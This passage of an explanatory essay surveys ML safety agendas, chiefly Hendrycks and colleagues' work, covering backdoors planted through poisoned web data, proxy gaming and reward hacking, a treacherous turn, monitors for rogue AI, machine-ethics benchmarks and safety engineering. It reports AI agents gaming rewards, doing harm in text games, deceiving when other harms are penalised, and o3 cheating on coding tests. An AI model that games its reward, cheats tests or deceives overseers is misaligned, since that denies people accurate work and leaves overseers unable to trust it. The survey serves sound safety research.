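Robustness covers hazards from outside the system, including both freak events and attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues use the stop sign to explain why freak events are hard to prepare for. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. A car should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one that appears on a shirt or an open gate. Each case is rare, but there are so many kinds that cars keep meeting new ones, and petabytes of driving data had not solved the problem. To measure progress, they propose benchmarks made of extreme distribution shifts that even people find difficult, and simulated environments in which a sudden shock permanently changes what comes next. LAION-C, with its stickers and tiles, is close to the first proposal, though it tests only still images.

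Monitoring deals with hazards that people might not notice in time. One is the backdoor, or trojan, a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. A face-recognition system that guards a building might work normally except that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the testers do not know which jewellery to try. Developers train models on material from the web, so the attacker may not need access to the company. A few poisoned images or snippets of code on a public site could be enough.

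Progress on backdoors is fairly easy to measure because one team can plant them and another can try to find them, and both improve their methods. To test tools that look for other hidden abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend implanting a known ability and checking whether the tool detects it.

In alignment, the hazard is the system's own objective. Wellbeing is hard to measure, so a designer substitutes an imperfect proxy, such as clicks or viewing time, and the system learns to raise the proxy without serving the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues call this proxy gaming. It is much the same as reward hacking, but they describe it as a form of adversarial attack. Suppose one neural network has learned to score behaviour by how much people value it, and developers train a second network to earn high scores. The training reinforces any behaviour that the first network wrongly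 scores highly, just as an attacker looks for images that a classifier gets wrong. Methods that protect classifiers might therefore also protect learned rewards.

The paper calls for regularly testing learned rewards for loopholes. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) described one such test from a recent paper by Schulman and others. The researchers treat one reward model as the gold standard and use it to label which answer in each pair is better. They train a second reward model, the proxy, on these labels, then train a policy to maximise the proxy's score while tracking its score under the gold standard. With enough training the two scores diverge, and the gap shows how far the policy has gamed the proxy. The test doesn't require people to judge each answer by hand. But the gold standard is also a model, so a policy could score well on both and still produce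 answers people dislike.

Systemic safety covers hazards in the environment where people build and run AI. An aligned model is little help if a hacker can take over the computer it runs on. Bad decisions by institutions can also undermine safety, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons were reliable technology but became especially unsafe during the Cold War. For security, they want machine learning systems that detect intruders and that find and repair flaws in code. They would judge a system that predicts the next phase of an attack by how early it warns, what share of its warnings are correct, what share of attacks it catches, and how well it explains its warnings. In 2021 they called the severity of automated hacking speculative, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 has made it much less speculative.

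### What changed after 2016

All five problems from 2016 survive in some form, but only three have an obvious place in the new list.

| Problem in 2016 | Its place in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Alignment, as unintended consequences of a proxy |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, as proxy gaming |
| Distribution shift | Robustness to rare events, and anomaly detection under monitoring |
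| Scalable oversight | No heading of its own, though the paper suggests systems that verify statements people cannot check quickly |
| Safe exploration | No heading of its own, though the paper suggests teaching systems to obey constraints and act cautiously |

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" adds problems involving attackers, backdoors, calibration, honesty and unexpected abilities, along with all of systemic safety. Its alignment section also proposes teaching models about human values, which became a separate line of research. Because deliberate attacks appear throughout the list, the word "accident" no longer describes what it covers.

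"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" probably dropped safe exploration because Hendrycks thought safety researchers had focused too much on reinforcement learning, where progress was slow and new methods might soon replace the old ones. That was a reasonable judgment in 2021, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train coding agents, and many of the clearest cases of reward hacking come from those agents.

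The 2016 agenda sorted failures by where a design went wrong, while the 2021 paper sorts research by the kind of protection it offers, so several areas can address one failure. Hendrycks and colleagues consider advances in robustness and monitoring "key to mitigating proxy gaming". This link between unreliable learning and wrong goals, which the 2016 agenda had left open, was a hypothesis. In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks was still asking whether researchers could make reward models more robust. Anomaly detectors also did poorly at catching the wrong goal in CoinRun, but that agent had a correct reward, so the result does not test proxy gaming directly.

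*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* went through revisions until June 2022, and the descriptions of two of its four areas changed. Hendrycks (2021) previewed the paper for the academic site AIhub in October 2021. That preview, *Unsolved ML safety problems*, described alignment as "steering ML systems" and called the fourth area External Safety. A later version of the paper renamed the fourth area Systemic Safety and described it as "reducing deployment hazards". The final abstract described alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" and systemic safety as "reducing systemic hazards".

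The chapter on systemic safety barely changed with its name, and kept cybersecurity and institutional decisions as its two examples. The new description of alignment is more significant. "Steering" suggests a tool that somebody has to point in the right direction, whereas an "inherent hazard" is dangerous even if nobody attacks it and nothing unusual happens. The new wording also fits a formula from risk analysis that Hendrycks used in 2022:

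risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces people's exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Because risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, reducing any one of them lowers the risk, even if the other two stay the same.

### The same problems as existential risks

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts on forums popular with people who worry about existential risk. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside revisit many of the areas covered in the 2021 paper and explain how each bears on that risk. They write that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" if it had dealt with existential risk at length.

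The post differs from the paper more in its reasons for studying these problems than in the problems themselves. The paper gives the example of a backdoor that lets an intruder into a building, while the post treats backdoors as a small-scale version of a "treacherous turn", when an AI that has behaved well turns on people once they can no longer correct it. The paper presents anomaly detectors as warning systems for operators, like those at nuclear plants, and the post presents them as watchdogs that might catch a rogue AI early.

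Power-seeking also grew from one brief mention in the paper to a full research area in the post, where the aim is to train models to avoid gaining more power than they need. Cooperation between AI systems went from a possible future topic to an area of its own. Proxy gaming became less prominent because Hendrycks and Woodside thought it was mostly a combination of robustness, anomaly detection and the search for unexpected abilities.

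They rate each area from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, which effective altruists often use to compare causes. Importance here means how much success would reduce existential risk, neglectedness means how few people work on the problem, and tractability means how readily more work would bring progress.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
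| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
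| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Neglectedness distinguishes the twelve areas better than importance, for which nine of them get top marks. Every area in alignment and systemic safety scores 3 for neglectedness, while those in robustness and monitoring score 1 or 2. By this estimate, the familiar research on accidents was important but needed extra people less than the newer topics did. The familiar areas also differed a good deal in size. The most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.

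The ratings are Hendrycks and Woodside's judgements, most supported by only a sentence or two. They do not add up the ratings or choose a best area, because they want researchers to spread their efforts across many areas in case some lead nowhere.

### The rule against capabilities externalities

A capabilities externality is the degree to which safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to minimize it. If thousands of people joined the field and made AI more powerful in the name of safety, they could bring the danger closer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a companion paper, likewise warns that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire.

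For each area, Hendrycks and Woodside ask how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much progress on the problem would help AI in general. Both questions matter for anomaly detection, which tends to improve as image classifiers become more accurate. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of AUROC, the usual score for anomaly detectors. A team that trains a larger model and gains four points of accuracy and two of AUROC has only followed the trend. A team that gains two points of AUROC without changing the classifier has improved safety without advancing general capabilities. More accurate classifiers would not be enough to solve the problem, since Hendrycks and Woodside calculated that even perfect accuracy would bring an AUROC of only about 88%.

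A badly chosen measure can hide the difference. One common measure of a model's confidence is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gives its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

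0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advise safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration. For a similar reason, they prefer honesty to truthfulness as a research goal. A model is honest if it states what it believes, even when it is mistaken. Truthfulness also requires it to be right, and accuracy is already the main goal of machine learning. Hendrycks said in the 2023 talk that researchers could make a lot of ordinary work look relevant to safety "by just calling accuracy truthfulness".

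Adversarial robustness passes the test most clearly, at least for images. General progress barely improves it, and nearly all the methods for increasing it don't improve accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training lowers that accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues found. The result is less clear for text. Training on program-generated attacks does little for a model's general ability, but training on misleading examples written by people seems to improve it.

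The argument for the importance of robustness is based on proxy gaming. If a future AI pursues goals that another AI has learned from people, it could exploit any flaw in the learned goals. Hendrycks and Woodside even suggest that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise. That would require much more than today's robustness, which usually means resisting small changes to an image, because an AI seeking a high score could consider any action. They accept this, and ask for defences against large and unforeseen attacks. They list other objections, including that little seems to carry over between images and text, and that two intelligent systems might collude instead of one attacking the other.

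The lost accuracy shows a weakness in the rule. A method that makes a system less capable has no capabilities externality, but companies have little reason to adopt it. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that the loss could remain a problem, although researchers were slowly reducing it.

The rule also excludes some work that many people would call alignment. Chatbot developers often train models on people's choices between answers. Hendrycks and Woodside think this training has obvious externalities, because people prefer smarter models. In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks said that a disparaging name for it might be "business alignment". A company could fairly reply that a model that does what its users ask is aligned in the ordinary sense. But the company would probably do this training without encouragement from safety researchers if it also makes the model more useful in general.

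### Courses and recruitment

Hendrycks counted about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences, as concerning safety. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, he wrote that the problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* needed thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism community could supply. The target was over a third of the machine learning research community.

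Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to attract machine learning researchers with a course, a scholars programme, workshops and prizes. The course consists of videos and review questions. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning, found the course's engineering approach to safety especially valuable. One outsider's opinion cannot show whether the course changed what machine learning researchers work on.

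A community website, ML Safety, pointed readers to a discussion group and an account that shared new safety papers. Hendrycks also took the ideas to a mentoring programme for people who already wanted to work on alignment. Kay records in *SERI MATS* that trainees had to summarise the posts on complex systems and capabilities externalities, with bonus points for substantive disagreement. In May 2023, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Hendrycks's summary of the paper, also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2023).

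### Translation or concealment

Hendrycks gave academics one set of reasons for this research and forum readers another. He might have been honestly giving each audience the reasons it could use, or he might have been recruiting people to a cause without telling them what it was.

The paper's reasons are good regardless of what one believes about extinction, which favours the first reading. A backdoor in a driving system is dangerous now, and Hendrycks said in 2023 that this research "strikes the sweet spot" because it also serves as a model for more extreme dangers. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also presents the alarming ideas to its academic readers. It warns that advanced systems might deceive the people who monitor them, seek power or try to preserve themselves, and it includes the argument about proxy gaming on which the existential case for adversarial robustness depends. Hendrycks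 and Woodside then posted the rest of their reasons on public forums under their own names. The community website also openly described its subject as "reducing risks from advanced AI systems".

But "would not have been receptive" is an admission that the paper's content was influenced by how readers were expected to react, and not only by relevance. Some of the reasons for choosing problems were also strategic. Hendrycks and Woodside favour adversarial robustness partly because it helps to build a safety community. Few people associated backdoor research with safety, and Hendrycks and Woodside saw this as "an opportunity to focus the field towards greater x-risk relevance". Elsewhere in the series, they advise care in moving the limits of acceptable discussion, and report that Hendrycks had originally gone into AI to reduce existential risk, so the motive predated the paper.

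"Concealed" still seems too strong for a motive that Hendrycks explained in public the following year. The omission did little harm to the technical work, since a reader can check whether a backdoor detector works without having a view about extinction. It matters more for priorities, because a student deciding whether to spend years on this research or on something like medical imaging would want to know that part of the case for it was human survival. The evidence also concerns Hendrycks much more than his three co-authors, whose reasons may have been different.

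The posts contain a written statement by an author who had adapted the case for safety to an academic audience, which Krueger's recollection of the years around 2015 lacks. They do not show that other people had done the same six years earlier. Hendrycks said in the 2023 talk that "safety" became diluted until it meant only self-driving cars, so some people switched to "alignment", which companies then diluted too. A programme that recruits academics with everyday reasons risks the same dilution, because they may take up the problems and ignore the purpose. Hendrycks and Woodside foresaw this and wanted researchers and funders who cared about existential risk to keep the work directed at that purpose.

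## Machine ethics and fairness in the ML safety agendas

In their 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues listed fairness among related problems outside their own subject, and described it as preventing machine learning systems from discriminating. They called such work urgent and expected it to overlap with research on accidents. In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues put fairness inside alignment, as one of the values a system should learn, alongside wellbeing and people getting what they deserve. They also proposed building agents that behave morally as well as pursue rewards.

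The move changed the meaning of "fairness". In 2016 the term referred to a system's effects, such as whether a bank's software refuses more loans to one group than it should. By 2021 it referred to a concept for a model to understand. A model that recognises an unfair reason for refusing a loan can still refuse too many loans to people from one district.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside went further, defining machine ethics as making models that act ethically and calling it "an alternative formulation of Alignment". They reasoned that a powerful AI needs goals that still make sense if the world changes enormously. Wellbeing and impartiality would still matter in such a world, but people's preferences between book summaries would be little help. They also proposed an automated "moral parliament", in which several moral theories and the beliefs of different stakeholders would influence decisions.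 They expected this to be harder to game than a single theory, and wanted the system to request human help when uncertain.

### What ETHICS measures

The main test of moral knowledge in this programme predates the 2021 agenda. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short examples labelled to reflect common moral judgements. They hoped that models with moral knowledge could steer chatbots and eventually restrain agents that learn by trial and error.

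ETHICS covers four moral theories and everyday moral intuition, and the team explained each theory in terms familiar to computer scientists. They compared deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, to the constraints of safe reinforcement learning, virtue ethics to learning from exemplary demonstrations, and utilitarianism to maximising everyone's expected utility. The table shows the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model overall in 2020. The hard test contains examples chosen to be hard to answer from superficial cues.

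| Task | What the model has to judge | Guessing | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what somebody deserves, is reasonable | 6.3% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 6.3% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits somebody's behaviour | 8.2% | 64.1% | 37.8% |
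| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 50% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | 50% | 85.1% | 59.0% |

In one deontology example, somebody asks a friend to walk the dog. The friend can reasonably refuse because the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not because the neighbours don't walk theirs. Each request comes with several such excuses, and the model gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. With four yes-or-no answers, random guessing succeeds about 6.3% of the time (1 in 16). The rule also makes a fairly good model look poor. A model that gets 88% of individual answers right, with independent errors, gets all four right only 60% of the time (0.88⁴).

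The utilitarian task works differently. The model gives each situation s a number U(s) for its pleasantness, and learns from pairs that people have ranked. If people prefer s₁ to s₂, training reduces

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores s₁ two points higher and 2.13 if it scores s₁ two points lower. The final score depends only on the order, so a model can do well even if its scale of values is strange. RoBERTa-large assigned 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 14.9 to winning $101,000. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than the narrator being in a severe car accident.

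Newer models do much better in English, although their results are scored differently. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested open models on translated versions of the tasks and reported F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 and 0.87 in English, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.57 and 0.60. In Hindi, the Qwen model scored 0.13 on one of these tasks and 0.93 on the other. This gap within one language looks more like a failure to follow the task than a moral disagreement.

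### Harmful acts in text games

A model that predicts moral judgements well may not act on them. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tests behaviour in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open door". Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling the morally significant events. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1.

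The games often reward bad behaviour. A player can earn points for gruesomely killing a lizard but none for helping an old man. In expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent trained only on points therefore learns that some harmful actions earn points.

Their remedy was an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. The agent already estimates the long-term reward of each action a in a situation c, written Q(c, a). The conscience gives the action an immorality score f(a), and the agent then chooses according to

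Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) is above a threshold, and Q(c, a) otherwise.

A ten-point penalty is so large in these games that it amounts to a ban. Harm in the table is the total seriousness of a player's harmful acts towards others in one attempt. The team started the agents at five positions, from the beginning of a game to 80% of the way through an expert's solution, so the last column gives the agent's score as a share of the points still available.

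| Player | Harm | Share of remaining points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Same agent with the learned conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Same agent with the correct labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's solution | 14.12 | 100% |

The learned conscience cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of points, even though its language model was right on only 63.4% of the hard commonsense examples. Even with these head starts, the agents won less than 4% of the remaining points, so they completed few of the steps where success might require harm. The expert solutions avoid most unnecessary wrongdoing but still cause far more harm in total than the agents did, which suggests that a more capable agent would face a harder choice between earning points and avoiding harm.

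Agents that play better do show a trade-off. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a later benchmark of text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. An agent trained only on reward earned 29.7 points on average and committed 62% more violations than an agent that acted at random. The team then mixed its choices with those of a moral classifier:

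π(a) = (1 − α) × P_reward(a) + α × P_moral(a).

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a, and α sets the classifier's influence. With α at 0.5, violations fell to the random agent's level, but the score fell to 15.6 points. An agent trained with an artificial conscience kept 27.7 points, with only 6% more violations than random play. The loss in score therefore depended heavily on the method. Mixing in the classifier after training has the advantage of not requiring the agent to be retrained.

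Mujtaba and colleagues also found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deception is often the milder option in the games. Penalising one harm may therefore increase another.

Language models have since played the Jiminy Cricket games directly. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 got through an average of 37.8% of each game without hints and had a harm score of 17.2. Grok 4 got through less, 31.2%, but had a harm score of 30.4, so progress alone does not explain the harm. Extending Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs from 500 steps to 800 raised its progress only from 23.2% to 25.4%, but raised its harm score from 15.9 to 39.8. These scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because the runs are longer and the measure of progress is new.

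The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now counts such behaviour as a safety risk. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the risk index on its public dashboard averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests. The others cover dangers such as help with virology and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Because the index is a single average, it is hard to tell whether a model with a good score behaves well in the games or just refuses questions about viruses.

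### Where fairness and robustness are the same problem

The 2016 agenda came closest to fairness in its discussion of distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that speech recognisers trained on standard recordings do badly on accented speech and are usually overconfident in their transcriptions of it. They treated this as a reliability problem, but people with those accents could reasonably call it discrimination.

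Suppose 90% of a company's recordings come from speakers with a common accent and 10% from speakers with a regional one. The company can choose between two speech recognisers.

| Recogniser | Error, common accent | Error, regional accent | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 22% | 4.0% |
| B | 5% | 7% | 5.2% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error and so favours A, which fails regional speakers 11 times as often as other speakers. If the company then starts selling in the region, where the proportions of the two groups are reversed, A's average error rises to 20%, while B's rises only to 6.8%. A's high error rate on regional speakers makes it both unfair to them and fragile under distribution shift.

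Worst-group training would pick B. If E_g(θ) is the average error of a model with internal numbers θ on group g, the aim is to find

min over θ of [ max over g of E_g(θ) ].

In practice, the training procedure gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. The formula has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups of people instead of changes to an image. Training this way also protects against any change in the mix of groups, as long as the error within each group stays the same. If w_g is a group's share and E_g is its error, the average error is the sum of w_g × E_g, which can't exceed the largest E_g. B's average error therefore stays at or below 7% for any mix. Reweighting the training data also helps, but the company has to know the new mix in advance.

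Worst-group training requires somebody to decide which groups to track, and a regional speaker with a stammer may belong to a group that nobody listed. If a group has few recordings, the model can memorise them and still fail on new speakers. The score also depends only on the worst group's error, so a recogniser with 7% error for everyone scores the same as B, although it is worse for most people and better for nobody.

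### Where they part

Equal accuracy across groups is not enough to show that a model is fair, because there are several error rates that could be equalised. Suppose a bank's model flags 80% of the applicants who would default on a loan and 20% of those who would repay, in each of two groups. In the first group, 50 of every 100 applicants would default. The model flags 40 of them and 10 applicants who would repay, so 80% of its flags are correct. In the second group, only 20 of every 100 would default. The model flags 16 of them and 16 who would repay, so only half its flags are correct. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against someone in the second group, even though the error rates are equal. Making flags equally reliable for both groups would generally require unequal error rates.

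In the ETHICS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues mention this conflict between fairness criteria and conclude that mathematical definitions are too rigid. They prefer to test whether a model recognises fair and unfair reasons in everyday situations. That may capture more of what people mean by fairness, but someone still has to decide which applicants will bear the bank's mistakes and whose interests that decision should serve.

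Redress has even less to do with robustness. A customer whom the bank wrongly refused may want an explanation, a new decision or compensation, and a lower error rate for future applicants provides none of these. Some people will also object to a system that works perfectly, such as software an employer uses to watch its staff. This harm need not be an accident in the 2016 sense, since the employer may intend it. Raji and Dobbe demand that affected people have a say in what a system must not do, which addresses this kind of case where better training cannot.

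### Objections to learning ethics from crowds

The same question of who decides arises for ETHICS. Its examples came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, mostly paid workers on an online marketplace, with some longer stories from Reddit. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues that choosing an ethical theory for a machine means choosing whose values to strengthen, which could marginalise other traditions, especially while a few cultures dominate AI development.

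The ETHICS team partly anticipated this. They included several theories because people disagree about which is right, and they checked the commonsense labels with annotators in India, who matched 93.9% of them. This agreement is better evidence about the dataset's examples than about morality in general, because the team had avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment and discarded examples on which workers disagreed. They also kept only Reddit stories on which at least 95% of voters agreed.

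Widely shared moral views can also be wrong, and if powerful systems adopted today's majority views, they might entrench errors that later generations would have corrected. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that a moral catastrophe may even now be going on unnoticed. They propose building AI that does original moral philosophy and finds inconsistencies in accepted views, though they mention the objection that nobody would trust moral progress that came from a machine.

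Other critics think ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine, so they would leave it out and train models on people's preferences instead. Hendrycks and Woodside reply that this is implicitly a moral theory too, preference utilitarianism. The reply is sound, but it doesn't answer the related worry that people will lose autonomy if machines make moral decisions for them. Hendrycks and Woodside's moral parliament would keep people involved by asking them for help with uncertain cases. That requires a model to recognise contested questions, and the models of 2020 were bad at this. The best had an AUROC of 69% at telling controversial stories from clear ones, where guessing scores 50%.

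Another objection is technical. An agent that maximised value as scored by RoBERTa-large would turn down an extra $1,000, and a more capable agent might find worse mistakes to exploit. This is proxy gaming, with a model of morality as the proxy. The ETHICS paper says that its dataset can measure moral knowledge but is too small to instil it soundly. The Jiminy Cricket paper likewise advises strongly against using its labels in deployed systems. These limits are sensible, and they leave robustness research with the harder job of building a moral model that withstands optimisation.

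### The values that language models express

By 2026, leading models' answers to moral questions often looked better than people's. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared people and models on criteria from three moral theories, with scores out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 89, Qwen 3.5 84, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83 and people 74. People scored lowest on practical wisdom, with 59 to GPT-5's 79. Because the scores rate only moral answers, they are weak evidence of what a model would do when acting well means giving something up.

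Different developers' models also express somewhat different values. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave nine model families a questionnaire. They differed most on courage, where Claude scored 83 and DeepSeek 72. Claude also scored highest on truthfulness, and GPT on temperance. But each family completed it only a few times, and the margins of error reached four points or more, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

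Language models behave less impressively under pressure. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language model agents in repeated games where each player gains by letting the others down, including the prisoner's dilemma. Even when the researchers described the situation in explicitly moral terms, the agents often failed to act morally, especially when doing so would lower their payoff. The 2021 agenda had warned of this gap, noting that sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it. In METR's programming tests, o3 similarly cheated in ways it recognised as unwanted.

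## Safety engineering in the Center for AI Safety's account of catastrophe

Safety engineering is the discipline of identifying hazards in engineered systems and analysing and reducing their risk. Safety engineers work on refineries, aircraft and nuclear plants, and they assume that any part of a system may fail, including the people who run it. On that assumption, people who teach a model good values also need a plan for when it does not act on them.

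Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used ideas from safety engineering to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) as a guide for machine learning researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which they wrote with Woodside, addressed the general public. Hendrycks then included a chapter on safety engineering in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The chapter's web page, *Safety Engineering* (2024), places AI safety within the wider discipline, an idea that *What Is AI Safety?* describes as increasingly popular.

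### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of a chemical plant to explain the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Switching to less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from any town reduces exposure, and giving the workers protective clothing reduces vulnerability. The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than for calculating risk.

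*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a very capable AI, that ability may be zero, and the formula then makes the risk "limitlessly great". This conveys why extinction differs from a chemical leak. But the formula gives every existential risk the same infinite score, however unlikely the event, so it cannot help anyone choose which risk to work on.

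For finer comparisons, Hendrycks and Mazeika count "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p),

so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. As with the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, small chances of failure add up over many steps. If failures are independent, an AI agent with three nines has only about a 37% chance of taking 1,000 actions without a failure, while an agent with four nines has about a 90% chance. Each extra nine makes the average wait for a failure ten times longer, however many nines the system already has. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that this work does not suffer steeply diminishing returns.

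Most industries stop trying to improve reliability once they consider the remaining risk acceptable. According to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), the largest single risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 risk of disaster on a crewed mission. Hendrycks and Mazeika think no such threshold exists for existential risks, which "cannot be tolerated even once". Even the refinery's figure, applied to human extinction, would add up to about 1% per century. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that total reliability is impossible, so their rule gives developers a reason to keep improving a system but no way to decide when it is safe enough to release.

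### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks into four classes by cause. Most of their discussion of safety engineering appears under organisational risks, but ideas from the 2022 guide also apply to the other three classes.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Example | Relevant idea from safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | A "threat", meaning a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability |
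| AI race | Environmental or structural | Companies hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals | Competitive pressure as a contributing cause of accidents |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A laboratory releases a dangerous model by mistake | Normal accidents, high-reliability organisations, layered defences |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI deceives its developers or seeks power | An "inherent hazard", which comes from the system itself |

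The formula covers all four classes. For example, restricting access to dangerous models reduces exposure to malicious use, and alignment research tries to make a rogue AI less likely. In the textbook, Hendrycks matches organisational risks with the chapter on safety engineering and rogue AIs with a chapter on single-agent safety, though he calls the match imperfect. The classes overlap, since a company's defences against its own mistakes may also have to stop a rogue AI.

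### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of some valves, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. A designer checking the tag or the lights alone would have found nothing wrong.

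Deep learning systems are harder to understand than reactors, and their parts are less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an accident at OpenAI in which researchers cleaning up code flipped the sign of the reward. The model was supposed to learn to write helpful and uplifting text, but overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people, but researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

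Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from Perrow's work that developers should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes, as well as on preventing accidents. One method is loose coupling, which separates the parts of a system so that a fault in one does not quickly spread to the rest. This is harder with AI than with a nuclear reactor, because anyone who obtains a leaked model can copy it.

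Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on research into high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems with very few disasters. Staff in these organisations report mistakes, investigate near misses and think constantly about what could go wrong. This research is more hopeful than Perrow's because it suggests that good management can prevent the accidents he considered normal. Hendrycks and colleagues use both, but they say that these practices are no panacea and that AI will need more.

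Safety culture is often poor even where the stakes are very high. A former launch officer disclosed that the US Air Force kept the unlock codes for its nuclear missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies appoint a chief risk officer, have an audit team that reports to the board, and provide evidence of safety before training begins. They also want at least 30% of research scientists to work on safety.

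A fictional story in the Center for AI Safety's account illustrates how little the title of chief risk officer can achieve. The officer warns against training a more capable model, but the other executives think the company's procedures work well enough, and the officer reluctantly signs off. When the officer objects to an even larger model, the chief executive replies that the last warning came to nothing. The officer resigns but cannot speak publicly because of a non-disparagement agreement, and a more agreeable replacement approves the plan. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

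### When layers fail together

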